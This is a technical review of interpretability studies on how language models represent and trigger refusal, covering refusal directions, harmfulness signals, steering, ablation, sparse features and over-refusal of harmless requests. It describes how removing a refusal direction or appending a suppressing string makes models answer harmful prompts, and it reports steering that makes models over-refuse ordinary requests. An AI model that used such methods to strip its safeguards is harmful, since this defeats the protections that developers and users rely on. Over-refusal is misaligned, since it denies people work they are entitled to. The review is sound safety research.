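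$$\cos\big(x^{(l)}, \lambda\big) = \cos\big(x^{(l)}_{\text{without }\mu}, \lambda\big) \quad\text{and}\quad \cos\big(x^{(l)}, \mu\big) = \cos\big(x^{(l)}_{\text{without }\lambda}, \mu\big)$$

Removing one direction, in other words, must not change how strongly the activation points along the other, even after any number of nonlinear steps.

The researchers penalised violations of this criterion during the search and found several refusal directions that were approximately independent of the difference in means and of each other. Directions found later had weaker effects, but these were still much stronger than the effects of random vectors. Removing several directions at once from Gemma 2 2B had a larger effect than removing one, and removing four or more had a larger effect than removing the difference in means. Combining difference-in-means directions from several layers did not increase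 the effect in this way, so the independent directions seem to contribute something new.

This is less clear evidence about mechanisms. The researchers optimised all the directions towards the same target responses, which they had generated with the difference-in-means direction, and they acknowledge that this may have kept the search from finding fully distinct mechanisms. Their criterion also covers only how strongly each direction is present, not how later layers use it. A later component could add the effects of two independent directions, or one direction could scale the effect of the other. To distinguish these cases, researchers would need the double difference in the log-odds of refusal, but the published results are rates of harmful answers, which have the same scale problem as refusal rates.

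### Many kinds of refusal and one control

Models also decline safe requests when they lack the information or ability to fulfil them. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate directions for 11 categories of prompts that call for refusal or another kind of non-compliance. Some prompts concerned hate speech, crime or professional advice. Others were incomplete, had no definite answer, asked for something the model cannot do, or treated it as a human being. For each category, they took the difference in means between 32 such prompts and 32 harmless ones in Gemma-2-9B-it, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen-7B-Chat.

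In Gemma, the refusal directions for different categories typically had cosines between 0.4 and 0.6 with each other, but the cosine was 0.92 for hate speech and crime and only 0.13 for incomplete requests and general safety. Random variation in the choice of prompts cannot explain these differences, because directions from different samples of the same category had average cosines above 0.95. The directions formed two broad groups, one for safety and content policy and one for requests that the model could not properly answer. They were still fairly similar overall, since two random directions in a space of thousands of dimensions would have a cosine close to zero. Some of this similarity may come from the method, because the researchers drew the harmless prompts from the same pool for all but one category.

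They then steered the models along each direction on 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. Each pair of numbers in the table gives Gemma's refusal rate on harmful prompts, then its over-refusal rate on harmless ones, both in percent. The cosines are between each direction and the general safety direction.

| Steering direction | Cosine | Dose 10 | Dose 30 | Dose 60 | Dose 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
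| Incomplete requests | 0.13 | 94 / 20 | 92 / 38 | 94 / 47 | 98 / 88 |
| Treating the model as human | 0.23 | 95 / 24 | 95 / 38 | 100 / 66 | 100 / 97 |
| Unsupported requests | 0.30 | 89 / 22 | 91 / 38 | 95 / 69 | 99 / 96 |
| Indeterminate requests | 0.31 | 94 / 22 | 96 / 40 | 98 / 71 | 99 / 90 |
| Professional advice | 0.51 | 94 / 29 | 98 / 82 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| Hate speech | 0.70 | 94 / 22 | 98 / 65 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
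| Crime | 0.73 | 95 / 22 | 98 / 66 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| General safety | 1.00 | 95 / 25 | 97 / 59 | 100 / 99 | 100 / 100 |

With strong enough steering, every direction makes the model refuse almost everything. Joad and colleagues conclude that all the directions work like a single control knob, with nearly the same trade-off between refusal and over-refusal. At the highest steering strengths, this similarity is uninformative because both rates are close to 100 percent for every direction. At lower strengths, the trade-offs are similar but not identical. When the model refused 98 percent of harmful prompts, the over-refusal rate was 65 percent for the hate-speech direction, 82 percent for professional advice and 88 percent for incomplete requests.

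The cosines offer some independent support for a shared control. If later layers respond mainly to one direction, a category direction at a wide angle to it should need a higher dose. At dose 60, over-refusal rose from 47 to 71 percent across the top four rows, in the order of their cosines, and was close to 100 percent in the rest. Within the safety group, the effects did not follow the cosines. At dose 30, the professional-advice direction had the largest effect, although several others were closer to the general safety direction. That general direction is probably only a rough stand-in for whatever later layers respond to.

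The refusal rates at the start of these curves are uncertain. Joad and colleagues chose the test prompts so that an unmodified model would refuse half of each group. Yet at the lowest dose Gemma refused only 20 to 29 percent of the harmless prompts, and steering towards refusal is unlikely to have halved over-refusal. Llama's rates at zero dose are 44 percent for harmful prompts and 26 percent for harmless ones. Depending on the direction, a dose of 1.0 raised these only to 46–60 and 30–34 percent, while a dose of 2.5 raised them to 65–100 and 70–100 percent. Comparisons between doses are therefore more reliable than comparisons with the unmodified models.

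We would expect refusal and over-refusal to rise together, because steering gives every request the same push towards refusal. This resembles raising the bias $b$ in the additive score $s = b + \sum_i w_i f_i$. Requests close to the refusal threshold become refusals first, and the rest follow as the steering gets stronger. The dose-response curve shows how far the test prompts were from the threshold. It would have much the same shape whether the model had added each prompt's features or combined them through a gate.

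The directions did differ in the reasons the models gave for refusing. The researchers steered the models on 25 harmful prompts per direction and had a language model classify the refusals. In Gemma, the directions for unsupported requests and for treating the model as human always produced refusals that cited the model's limitations, such as having no body. The direction for incomplete requests mostly produced statements that the request was unclear, even in response to a clear question about stealing from an old woman. The safety directions led mainly to moral or legal objections. The differences were less consistent in the other two models. In Llama, for instance, safety objections were the most common type of refusal under the direction for treating the model as human, at 48 percent.

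### Why removal is more selective

Removing a direction revealed sharper differences between categories of refusal than adding one did. Joad and colleagues removed a single direction, derived from safety prompts, from Gemma and tested the model on 47 prompts per category that it normally refuses. Gemma then refused at most 15 percent of the prompts in any safety category, but 34 to 45 percent in the categories of prompts that were incomplete, indeterminate or unsupported, or that treated the model as human. Arditi and colleagues' finding that refusal requires a single direction therefore applies mainly to refusals of harmful requests.

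Removing a single category direction stopped few of Gemma's refusals, even though adding one had made it refuse almost everything. On a mixed set of prompts that Gemma normally refuses, removing any one of the 11 directions ended at most 14 percent of refusals, and for most directions it ended less than 4 percent. The calculation with $w$ suggests why. A direction with $c = 0.5$ has half the effect of $w$ per unit when added, so adding twice as much makes up the difference. Removing that direction leaves 75 percent of the component along $w$, and the removal can't be made stronger to compensate. An imperfectly aligned direction can therefore be enough to cause refusal without being necessary for it.

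A direction drawn from several categories should capture more of what they share. Such directions did end more refusals, but it is unclear how many because the study's figures conflict. Its summary reports that a direction built equally from all 11 categories ended between 69.5 and 87.1 percent of refusals in the three models. The detailed results give averages of 27 to 46 percent for directions of that kind, and the summary's figures match those for directions built from other selections of prompts.

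To examine over-refusal, Joad and colleagues computed the difference in means between harmless requests that Gemma refused and harmless requests that it answered. This difference was almost perpendicular to the usual refusal direction, which is the difference between refused harmful requests and answered harmless ones (the cosine was about 0.10). If the usual direction represented only the decision to refuse, the two should have been much closer, since both compare refused requests with answered ones. A refused hugging request might therefore differ from an answered one mainly in ways that the usual direction does not capture. It could still have a small component along that direction, which might be enough to cause a refusal when the request is near the border between being answered and refused.

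### Training a model to have backups

In *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, Coalson and Hong (2026) found that removing the difference-in-means direction from four ordinary models sharply increased harmful answers to 200 prompts. Any additional refusal directions in these models evidently did not work as backups, since other independent routes to refusal, each sufficient on its own, would have kept the models refusing. Coalson and Hong call such a system *fail-open* because it defaults to compliance when one part fails.

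They tried to train a *fail-closed* model, in which refusal survives the loss of any one part. In each of up to ten rounds, they identified an effective refusal direction, removed it along with all those from earlier rounds, and trained the model to refuse harmful requests without those directions. On harmless requests, they removed nothing and trained the model to stay close to its original answers.

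In Llama 3 8B, three of the ten directions, each added alone, brought the compliance rate on harmless requests below 10 percent, and two others brought it below 80 percent. On harmful requests, removing all ten together raised the rate of harmful answers only from 0 to 1 percent. The researchers also trained a comparison model, removing only the newest direction in each round. This model also had several directions that could cause refusals, but removing all ten raised the rate of harmful answers to 97 percent. Having several directions that can cause refusals therefore does not guarantee that any of them can replace the others.

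Coalson and Hong conclude that the ten directions are redundant. But if the model still refuses after all ten are removed together, its refusals must depend on something outside them, which the method trains the model to develop. The activations also suggest this. On harmful prompts, the first five directions had cosines of 0.07 to 0.08 with the model's activations, two to three times the values on harmless prompts. The last five had values near zero, so the model hardly seemed to use them in normal operation. The researchers suggest that the later rounds may have encouraged nonlinear mechanisms that a search for directions cannot find.

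The training pushes a model towards what circuit researchers call an OR gate, in which any one of several routes can produce a refusal. This could increase over-refusal, because each additional route is another way for a harmless request to trigger a refusal. Coalson and Hong tested this with 50 harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. After the training, the share that the models answered fell from 98 to 92 percent in Llama 3 8B, from 100 to 76 percent in Gemma 2 9B and from 72 to 46 percent in Llama 2 7B, but rose from 94 to 96 percent in Qwen 2.5 14B. Because the test used so few prompts and the training also changed the models in other ways, the declines cannot be attributed entirely to the backup routes.

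### How many directions, and how the model chooses

The number of refusal directions and the way a model settles conflicts are separate matters. Suppose one direction responds to requests about crime and another to requests about self-harm, and later layers combine them as

$$s = b + w_1\,r_1^{\top}x + w_2\,r_2^{\top}x$$

The model then has two refusal directions and simply adds their contributions. But a model with a single refusal direction could contain the interaction from the two-cue example, in which a benign context cuts harm's weight to a quarter. Researchers could steer refusal in either model, and they could not work out which model simply adds its evidence by counting directions.

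In ordinary models, removing a single direction can stop refusals, and adding the same direction can cause them. This is consistent with refusal directions being summed at the last stage and compared with a threshold. If refusal required several directions at once, as in an AND gate, adding just one to a harmless request would not cause it. If any one direction were enough, as in an OR gate, removing one would make no difference. Suppose a model refuses when its score is above zero, with a bias of −4 and two directions that each contribute 3 on a harmful request. The score is 2, so the model refuses. Removing one direction lowers the score to −1, and the model complies. On a harmless request that starts from −4, adding 6 along either direction raises the score to 2, and the model refuses.

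Addition is the simplest explanation for these results, but far from the only one, since the steering strengths used in experiments can exceed anything a real request would produce. Even if the last stage is a sum, gating or attention earlier in the model may have produced its inputs. Steering and ablation cannot reveal this, because they override the signal after earlier components have computed it. Patching studies have since traced the components through which steering acts.

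Arditi and colleagues ran one experiment on what determines the strength of the refusal signal. They took 128 harmful instructions that Qwen 1.8B refused and measured the signal at the last token. They repeated the measurement after adding to the end of each instruction a meaningless string that they already knew suppressed refusals, and again with random strings of the same length. The signal stayed high with the random strings but fell to about the level of harmless instructions with the suppressing string.

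The researchers then examined the eight attention heads that contributed most to the signal on harmful instructions. These heads normally attended to the instruction, but when the special string was present, much of their attention moved to the string and their contributions dropped. The same harmful words contributed less because of what followed them, which is hard to reconcile with a fixed weight for each feature. However, the evidence comes from one string in one small model, and the comparison lacks harmless instructions followed by the same string. Without that fourth condition, researchers cannot calculate the double difference, so the string may lower the signal by a similar amount on every request.

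## Experiments that separate judging a request harmful from refusing it

The string that suppressed refusals in Qwen 1.8B lowered the refusal signal, but it is unclear whether it interfered with the model's recognition that the instruction was harmful or blocked a step between that recognition and refusal. A direction computed from harmful requests that a model refuses and harmless ones that it answers can't distinguish these possibilities, because harm and refusal always occur together in that comparison. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) separates the two by studying requests on which models make mistakes and by measuring activations at two positions in the prompt.

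### Harm at the end of the instruction, refusal at the end of the template

The models were the chat versions of Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B. The first position was the last token of the user's instruction. The second was the last of the template tokens that follow it, where researchers usually measure refusal. Both positions have access to the whole instruction, but refusal seems to depend on the template tokens in between. When prompts omitted those tokens, the share of plainly harmful instructions that the models refused fell from 100 to 85 percent in Llama 2, from 96 to 59 percent in Llama 3 and from 98 to 81 percent in Qwen2. Omitting them also made the prompts differ from the format used in the models' chat training, which could explain part of the drop.

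At each position and layer, Zhao and colleagues averaged the activations for harmful instructions that the model refused ($\mu_R$) and for harmless ones that it answered ($\mu_A$). They then scored other requests by which average they resembled more:

$$s^{(l)}(x) = \cos\big(x^{(l)}, \mu_R^{(l)}\big) - \cos\big(x^{(l)}, \mu_A^{(l)}\big)$$

A positive score means a request is closer to the refused harmful group. The models' mistakes were useful for telling whether a position represents harm or refusal. Llama 3, for example, refused to explain how to "strangle options", a trading strategy. If a position represents harm, harmless requests that the model refused should have negative scores there, and harmful requests that it answered should have positive ones. If it represents refusal, the signs should be reversed.

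In all three models, the average scores at the end of the instruction tracked whether the request was harmful. At the last template token, they tracked whether the model refused it. This pattern appeared from the early layers onwards in Llama 3 and Qwen2, but only in later layers in Llama 2.

Averages across requests can hide many exceptions, so it helps to look at individual requests. For each one, the researchers averaged the score at the end of the instruction over all layers and used the sign of that average to classify the request as harmful or harmless. The table gives the percentage classified correctly.

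| Model | Harmless requests that the model refused | Harmful requests that the model answered |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 100 | 93.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 78.5 | 59.3 |
| Qwen2 7B | 91.6 | 54.6 |

In most over-refusals, therefore, the model refused even though its activations at the end of the instruction resembled those for a harmless request. There is weaker evidence that models answer requests they have judged harmful. In Llama 3 and Qwen2, over 40 percent of the harmful requests that the model answered scored as harmless, so the model may have missed the harm in those cases. The score is also an imperfect measure of what a model represents. In these two models, it flagged only about a third of the unsafe messages in ToxicChat, a collection of real user conversations.

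### The reply-inversion task

The harmfulness direction is the difference between the mean activations for harmful and harmless requests, measured at the end of the instruction. The refusal direction is the difference between the mean activations for refused and answered requests, measured at the last template token.

Zhao and colleagues mostly used the same kinds of requests for both, so their separation of harm from refusal depends on the choice of position. *ALTSTEER* (2026), a study of steering models towards safe alternatives, instead defines its refusal direction as the difference between harmful requests that the model refuses and those it answers. This removes much of the difference in harmful content, but probably not all, since a model may answer some harmful requests because it represents them as less harmful.

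In Llama 2, Zhao and colleagues' harmfulness and refusal directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.1. For comparison, requests that the model refused had an average cosine similarity of 0.57 with the refusal direction, and requests that it answered had −0.14. The low similarity between the two directions is weak evidence that they have separate roles, because they come from different token positions, where activations differ for many reasons.

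Adding either direction can make a model refuse harmless requests. In Llama 3, the harmfulness direction raised the refusal rate to 94 percent at the best layer, and the refusal direction raised it to 100 percent. In the other two models, the harmfulness direction was much less effective than the refusal direction. The researchers suggest that the harmfulness signal contributes to refusals but is not always enough to cause one.

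Since both directions can cause refusals, Zhao and colleagues needed a task in which they would have opposite effects. They took a request, such as how to kill the lights in a room, and added a question about whether the prompt could cause harm. The model had to reply "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. Without steering, the correct reply to the request about the lights is "No", a word that also begins many refusals. A harmful request should get "Certainly", which would normally begin a helpful answer. If a direction represents harm, adding it should change "No" to "Certainly". If it promotes the words of a refusal, adding it should keep the reply at "No". These were the results in Qwen2:

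| Request | Reply without steering | Intervention | Reply with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | No | Add harmfulness direction | Shifts to "Certainly" |
| Harmless | No | Add refusal direction | Mostly stays "No" |
| Harmless | No | Subtract refusal direction | Tends towards "Certainly" |
| Harmful | Certainly | Subtract harmfulness direction | Shifts to "No" |
| Harmful | Certainly | Subtract refusal direction | Mostly stays "Certainly" |

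The researchers found similar patterns with other wordings of the question and in Llama 3. The first and fourth rows are the best evidence that the harmfulness direction affects the model's judgement of the request. The third row shows most clearly that the refusal direction has a different effect. If it changed the reply by changing the model's judgement of harm, subtracting it would have made a request about the lights seem harmful, which is hard to believe. More likely, it affects whether the reply opens with a negative or an affirmative word.

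One reader of the researchers' summary objected to the term "refusal" in this task, where the refusal rate is the percentage of "No" replies. A model that replies "No" has answered the question rather than declined to answer it, so the reader argued that the refusal direction had failed to produce a real refusal, and that this might undermine the claim that it controls refusal at all. One of the authors replied that the prompt forces a choice between two words, and that the direction is named for what it usually does. In their view, fine-tuning teaches models to use certain words to refuse, and the direction mostly carries the signal for those words. Without the forced choice, the author expected mixed replies, with the model sometimes ignoring the question and declining. It remains open whether models also represent the more general idea of declining.

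Another weakness of the comparison is that the researchers added the harmfulness direction only to the tokens before the question, but added the refusal direction to every token, including the template. They did this because adding the refusal direction only to the instruction had almost no effect. The opposite results could partly reflect where each direction was added. In a further experiment that controls for this better, the researchers computed a harmful-minus-harmless direction at each of several positions and added each one to the same tokens, those before the question. In both Llama 3 and Qwen2, the direction from the end of the instruction was the most effective at changing "No" to "Certainly".

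The harmfulness direction also varies more across categories of harm than the refusal direction does. In Qwen2, the harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine of 0.6 with those for other categories, while the corresponding figure for refusal directions was 0.89. On harmful requests involving hate, harassment and violence, subtracting that category's harmfulness direction changed every reply to "No", and so did subtracting the direction for adult content. Subtracting the direction for political campaigning changed only 32 percent of replies. These results would fit the idea that several detectors for different harms feed one shared refusal signal.

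### What lies between harm and refusal

If a model can represent a request as harmful and still answer it, something other than the harmfulness signal must help determine the refusal signal. In the two-cue example, the benign cue could act in four ways. A high harmfulness score at the end of the instruction is evidence against only one of them, in which the cue stops the harm feature from forming. Researchers would need to measure the refusal signal for all four combinations of cues to tell the other three apart.

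In tests of other researchers' jailbreak prompts, Zhao and colleagues found that models sometimes failed to recognise harm and sometimes recognised it but failed to refuse. Some types of prompt lowered the refusal score but often left the harmfulness score high. Prompts that relied on persuasion sometimes lowered both. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026), a study of encoded prompts, explains that the two failures need different fixes. If a model has an intact representation of harm but no longer uses it, developers need to repair the link to refusal. If the representation itself has degraded, the model needs more or better safety data. Refusal rates are the same in both cases, and the study's probe failed to tell them apart.

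The two signals also seem to have different origins. When Zhao and colleagues made models accept harmful requests by fine-tuning them, the harmfulness scores of those requests barely changed. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) compared checkpoints from different training stages of OLMo-3 7B, an open model. The directions that distinguish moral content from neutral text had mostly formed by the end of pretraining, and later training rotated them by about 40 degrees. The refusal direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.155 with its nearest counterpart in the base model, so post-training must have built most of it.

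Reblitz-Richardson then tested how much moral content affects refusal in OLMo-3. Using a form of activation patching on 42 pairs of matched requests, he swapped only the part of the activation that lay within a chosen set of directions. As he enlarged the set from a single harm direction to the wider moral subspace, the effect on the model's moral judgements kept growing, but the effect on refusal levelled off at what the harm direction alone had produced. About three-quarters of the causal influence on refusal lay outside the moral subspace, so features unrelated to harm could account for much of it. Removing the refusal direction ended the model's refusals but hardly changed its moral judgements.

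These causal results come from one model. In Llama 3.1 8B, refusal did depend on broader moral content, and the result for Qwen2.5 7B was inconclusive. The geometric evidence also calls for caution, because activations varied along only 8 to 15 effective dimensions at the template token where Reblitz-Richardson compared the directions for refusal and moral judgement. In OLMo-3 the cosine between the two was 0.10, but unrelated directions could easily have a cosine as high as 0.41. He interprets the low value as active separation, but concedes that having so few dimensions at this token makes it easy to find moral content and refusal at right angles.

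### Tracing refusal from the harmful word

Zhao and colleagues chose their two positions before the steering experiments. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal*, instead patched every position in turn to find where a harmful word has its effect. They began with "How to make a bomb?" and "How to make a cake?" in Qwen2.5 3B. They copied activations from the bomb prompt into the run on the cake prompt, one token position and three consecutive layers at a time, and checked whether the model now refused.

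Patching the tokens before "cake" had no effect because the activations there are identical in both runs. Patching the word itself had a strong effect from the early layers, since this amounts to replacing "cake" with "bomb". Patching the question mark did almost nothing in the early layers and had its strongest effect in the middle layers. The effect weakened over the following tokens and partly recovered at the last token. In 40 further pairs of prompts, aligned at the harmful word, the effect was again strongest in the middle layers at the tokens just after that word. At later tokens, it was strongest in deeper layers.

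Hu and colleagues conclude that the model constructs its refusal at these middle tokens and that the last token carries a weaker version. This seems to conflict with the finding that the template tokens represent refusal. But in the bomb example, the question mark is the last token of the instruction, where Zhao and colleagues found the harmfulness signal. A patch there replaces the whole activation, so it could cause a refusal by supplying evidence of harm that the model uses at later tokens, even if the question mark contains no refusal signal.

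The effect may also be weaker at the last token because a patch there leaves the earlier tokens with information about a cake, which the model can still use as it writes. Some patches made the model begin with "I'm" but continue with "happy". A patch at the question mark, by contrast, affects everything that attends to it, including all the template tokens. The experiment also copied activations only into harmless runs, so it shows where harmful information is enough to cause a refusal, but not which positions a normal refusal requires.

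### When the model reasons before it answers

An ordinary chat model has to settle the conflict before the first word of its reply. A reasoning model first writes a *chain of thought*, a passage of intermediate reasoning, and everything it writes there becomes input for what follows. For a request $x$ and a chain $c$, the probability of refusal is

$$P(\text{refuse}\mid x) = \sum_c P(c\mid x)\,P(\text{refuse}\mid x, c)$$

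The model can therefore settle the conflict through the chain it writes or through its response to that chain. With the hugging request, a sentence in the chain about greeting friends would add a benign cue that the user never supplied. Even if the cues in each chain simply added up, refusal rates averaged over many chains could show an interaction, for the same reason that rates averaged over many requests could.

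Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, measured how much the chain of thought affects compliance in four open reasoning models. They generated five chains for each of 1,946 harmful or borderline prompts, then five answers for each chain. In all four models, compliance varied less among answers that followed the same chain than among all answers to the same prompt. In OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B, the chain almost entirely determined how far the answer complied, with an average standard deviation within a chain of 0.003 on a scale from 0 to 1.

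To find where in the chain the outcome was determined, the researchers selected 32 prompts per model that had produced different outcomes from different chains. They kept the first sentence of a chain, then the first two and so on, and had the model write the rest ten times from each point. In a Llama 8B model trained on the outputs of the larger DeepSeek-R1, the first sentence often determined the outcome. On one prompt, two openings with nearly the same meaning led to average compliance scores of 0.98 and 0.00. In GPT-OSS-20B, whose developers trained it to reason about safety policies, the outcome emerged more gradually. The models also differ in size, so their training may not explain the difference.

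Other studies give different impressions of when reasoning models settle on refusal, partly because they measure different things:

- *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) reports that refusal or compliance is already strongly decodable at the start of the chain, and that passages which look like deliberation have little influence on the answer.
- *First Token Matters* (2026) examines which words the layers favour at that same point. The deep layers suppress words such as "Sorry" in favour of openings such as "Okay", whether or not the model refuses in the end.
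- *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) uses a probe to follow refusal through the chain. In models with poor safety records, the reading drops abruptly at the last tokens of the reasoning. It drops little or not at all in models with better records, and sometimes rises.

The first two findings are compatible, because an activation can contain information about the eventual answer while the next word is a routine opening. Refusal researchers who measure the logits of the first word would miss that information. The third finding is harder to reconcile with an outcome fixed at the start. However, a probe's reading may change without affecting the answer, and the prompts of Yamaguchi and colleagues show that the outcome is sometimes undecided when the chain begins.

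Removing a single refusal direction also has less reliable effects in reasoning models. Yamaguchi and colleagues found that it increased harmful answers in all four models, but less reliably than in ordinary chat models, and scores on harmless reasoning tests typically fell by 5 to 30 percent. In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the effect of the direction from that of the reasoning chain in the same Llama-based DeepSeek model. On 100 harmful instructions that the model normally refused, they steered it away from refusal with either its original chain or one it had written under steering. They also tested the chain written under steering without steering the model further. The table gives the percentage of instructions the model complied with.

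| | Original chain | Chain written under steering |
|---|---|---|
| No steering of the answer | 0 | 48 |
| Steering of the answer | 39 | 94 |

With no chain, steering led to compliance on 70 percent, so the original chain must have supported refusal. Yang and colleagues conclude that the activations and the chain jointly carry the refusal signal.

Their four conditions make it possible to check whether the two effects add. The separate effects are 39 and 48 percentage points, which sum to 87, and the joint effect is 94. The seven-point difference is small, given that the safety classifier agreed with human labels on only 86 percent of 50 responses. In log-odds, the result depends on the baseline, which is zero because the researchers selected instructions that the model refused. If the true baseline were 3.6 percent, the two effects would add exactly on this scale, and if it were lower, the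 joint effect would be smaller than the sum. The results are therefore compatible with the model adding evidence from its own reasoning to a signal it already had.

*A Case Study of How Intuition and Reasoning Interact in Language Models* argues for a more structured account in GPT-OSS-120B, a larger relative of GPT-OSS-20B. The paper identifies three directions: a *harmful* vector, which represents harmfulness before any deliberation; a *mismatch* vector, which represents whether the prompt and the chain of thought fit together; and a standard refusal vector.

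Of the three, the refusal vector best separated the two kinds of request, but it was poor for control because steering along it tended to make the model deliberate endlessly. The harmful vector changed behaviour smoothly, though strong steering along it damaged the model's other abilities. This contrast suggests caution about applying results from ordinary chat models to models that deliberate.

The mismatch vector seemed to affect how much the model relied on its own reasoning. Steering along it produced abrupt compliance in one direction and self-doubt and repetitive loops in the other. In the study's interpretation, the vector is a coupling mechanism that controls whether the chain of thought can override the initial harmfulness signal. If so, the same reassuring sentence in the chain could have a large or small effect depending on the state of the coupling.

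## Sparse-feature studies: what raises and lowers the refusal signal

Harmfulness and refusal directions are averages over many requests, so finding what raises or lowers the refusal signal on one request requires a finer breakdown of the model's activations. Researchers usually get this from an SAE. *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal* does so for the hugging request in Gemma-2-2b-it.

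### The refusal gradient

The researchers computed the refusal direction $\hat r$ in the usual way, at layer 15 and the last template token. They then looked for features in layer 5 that affect the signal ten layers later. If $x_i^{(5)}$ is the activation at prompt token $i$ in layer 5, the *refusal gradient* at that token is

$$g_i = \frac{\partial\,\big(\hat r^{\top} x^{(15)}_{\text{last}}\big)}{\partial x_i^{(5)}}$$

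This is the direction in which a small change to the early activation raises the later refusal signal fastest. Each SAE feature $j$ has its own direction $d_j$, so the researchers scored the features by how well they line up with the gradient, summed over the prompt:

$$G_j = \sum_i g_i^{\top} d_j$$

A score of 2 means that adding a small amount of the feature at every prompt token raises the refusal signal by about twice that amount. A negative score means that adding the feature lowers the signal. The researchers acknowledge that they chose layer 5 arbitrarily, and summing over tokens may hide effects specific to one word.

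For the hugging request, these were the five features with the highest scores and the five with the lowest:

| Raise the refusal signal | Lower the refusal signal |
|---|---|
| Sexual content | Social gesture |
| Sexual violence | Farewell |
| Domination | Accepting visitors |
| Pursuing | Notifications in software |
| Military attack | Greetings such as "hello" |

The scores do not show that the features have fixed weights, although the table resembles additive competition, with alarming readings of "hugging" on one side and mostly friendly ones on the other. Any smooth function has a gradient, whether or not its inputs interact. The scores also leave out how active each feature is. In the additive formula, $G_j$ corresponds to the weight $w_j$, not the contribution $w_j f_j$, so "sexual content" could top the list without being active on the hugging request. Researchers at Anthropic, whose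 work inspired the method, had used a score that multiplies the gradient by the feature's activation, which comes closer to measuring an actual contribution.

A feature's label also doesn't reliably predict whether it raises or lowers the refusal signal. For the request about a laboratory experiment, a feature for medical care was among the five that pushed most strongly towards refusal, although one might expect a medical context to make the request seem more innocent.

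To test whether the features cause refusals, the researchers added some of the high-scoring ones, one at a time, to the prompt's layer-5 activations, generally at the feature's maximum recorded activation. They did not change the reply's activations. Gemma then refused the hugging request for reasons that matched the feature. With the sexual-content feature, it declined to write sexually explicit material, and with the domination feature, it said that hugging people without their consent is assault. The other two prompts gave similar results. A feature for infectious disease led to a refusal that mentioned a dangerous pathogen, and a feature for scams made Gemma refuse to help with fraud when the user had asked how to get paid.

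One reader of the write-up warned against relying on these explanations. A model's refusal seems to be determined before the model writes its justification, so the text is only indirect evidence of the cause. Adding the refusal direction itself also produced a justification from Gemma, which cited consent and cultural differences. Explanations that match the added feature do show that the feature's content affected the reply.

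The researchers' measurements of the refusal signal are better evidence. The top three features for the hugging request raised the signal much more than randomly chosen features did. The effect peaked at strengths around the features' maximum natural activation. If the features had fixed weights, the signal would have kept rising in a straight line. This curve does not show that features interact, but it means that a weight estimated from tiny changes does not hold for large ones. The researchers also suspect that gradients are less informative for requests the model already refuses, because the signal may be close to its maximum. If so, each harm feature would have less effect when others had already raised the signal, and their effects on the signal would not be additive.

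### The untested side of the list

There is no comparable evidence for the features that lower refusal. *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal* lists the benign features on the basis of gradients but reports no steering test of them, and the whole study used three hand-made prompts. Gemma already answered the hugging request, so steering towards "social gesture" would not have visibly changed its decision, but it could still have changed the refusal signal. Researchers could measure that signal on the unmodified request, with "sexual content" added, with "social gesture" added, and with both. The double difference of these four values would show whether the benign feature subtracts a fixed amount from the signal or weakens the harmful feature's effect.

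Other researchers have lowered over-refusal by intervening on activations, but mostly without a named benign feature. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible*, started from harmless requests that sound harmful and that the model refuses, such as how to kill a Python process (a running computer program). They subtracted the average activation for ordinary harmless requests from the average for these ones, which gave a *false-refusal vector* $w$. This vector overlapped with the usual refusal direction $\hat r$, so they also computed the part of it that is perpendicular to that direction:

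$$w' = w - \hat r\,\hat r^{\top} w$$

The table gives the percentage of requests that Llama 2 7B answered after each vector was removed. The last two columns show results for test sets of harmless requests that tend to trigger refusals.

| Vector removed | Harmful requests | OR-Bench-Hard | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.3 | 14.8 | 13.6 |
| Refusal direction | 93.0 | 100 | 93.0 |
| False-refusal vector | 46.1 | 100 | 90.0 |
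| Perpendicular part only | 3.1 | 65.6 | 57.6 |

Removing the perpendicular part ended many over-refusals, and the model still refused almost all harmful requests. (The paper's main results put the last figure at 42.4, which is still a large increase.) The four other models also answered more of OR-Bench-Hard's harmless requests. The smallest gain was in Gemma 7B, from 61 to 74 percent, and in Llama 2 70B the share rose from 5 to 31 percent. Over-refusals therefore depend partly on something outside the usual refusal direction, which fits Joad and colleagues' finding that refused and answered harmless requests differ mainly outside that direction.

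Even so, Wang and colleagues removed a component that raises refusal, which is a positive term in the additive formula. Removing it doesn't show whether the model also has negative terms. The result for harmful requests is also ambiguous, because those requests may lack the removed component, or they may have lost just as much of the refusal signal but stayed well above the threshold. Compliance rates can't distinguish these cases, although log-odds could. The researchers computed a refusal score in log-odds, but used it to select requests and vectors.

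Models that answer questions using retrieved documents sometimes refuse a harmless question because the documents contain harmful text. *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) reports that steering towards activations typical of safe answers substantially reduced such refusals in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 1.5 7B. This intervention lowers refusal by adding a direction, which is closer to what a benign-context feature is supposed to do. But the researchers derived the direction from whole activations, so it may mix signs of an innocent question with a general tendency to answer.

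*REINS* (2026) takes the opposite approach to the same problem, suppressing SAE features to strengthen refusals of harmful requests. If suppressing a feature makes refusals more likely, that feature was inhibiting them, but it need not represent an innocent reading of the request. Any feature that supports compliance could have the same effect.

One named feature has a measured negative influence on the refusal signal, though the evidence comes from attribution. In *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to refuse disguised harmful requests and analysed how its activations changed. One dominant direction predicted refusal, and smaller, perpendicular directions responded to particular aspects of a prompt. The researchers estimated how much each smaller direction contributed to the dominant direction in a later layer, a measure called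 relevance. On a hand-written example, a direction that responded to "imagine", "fictional" and "hypothetical" had a relevance of −0.108, while one in the same layer that responded mainly to the harmful topic had a relevance of +0.517.

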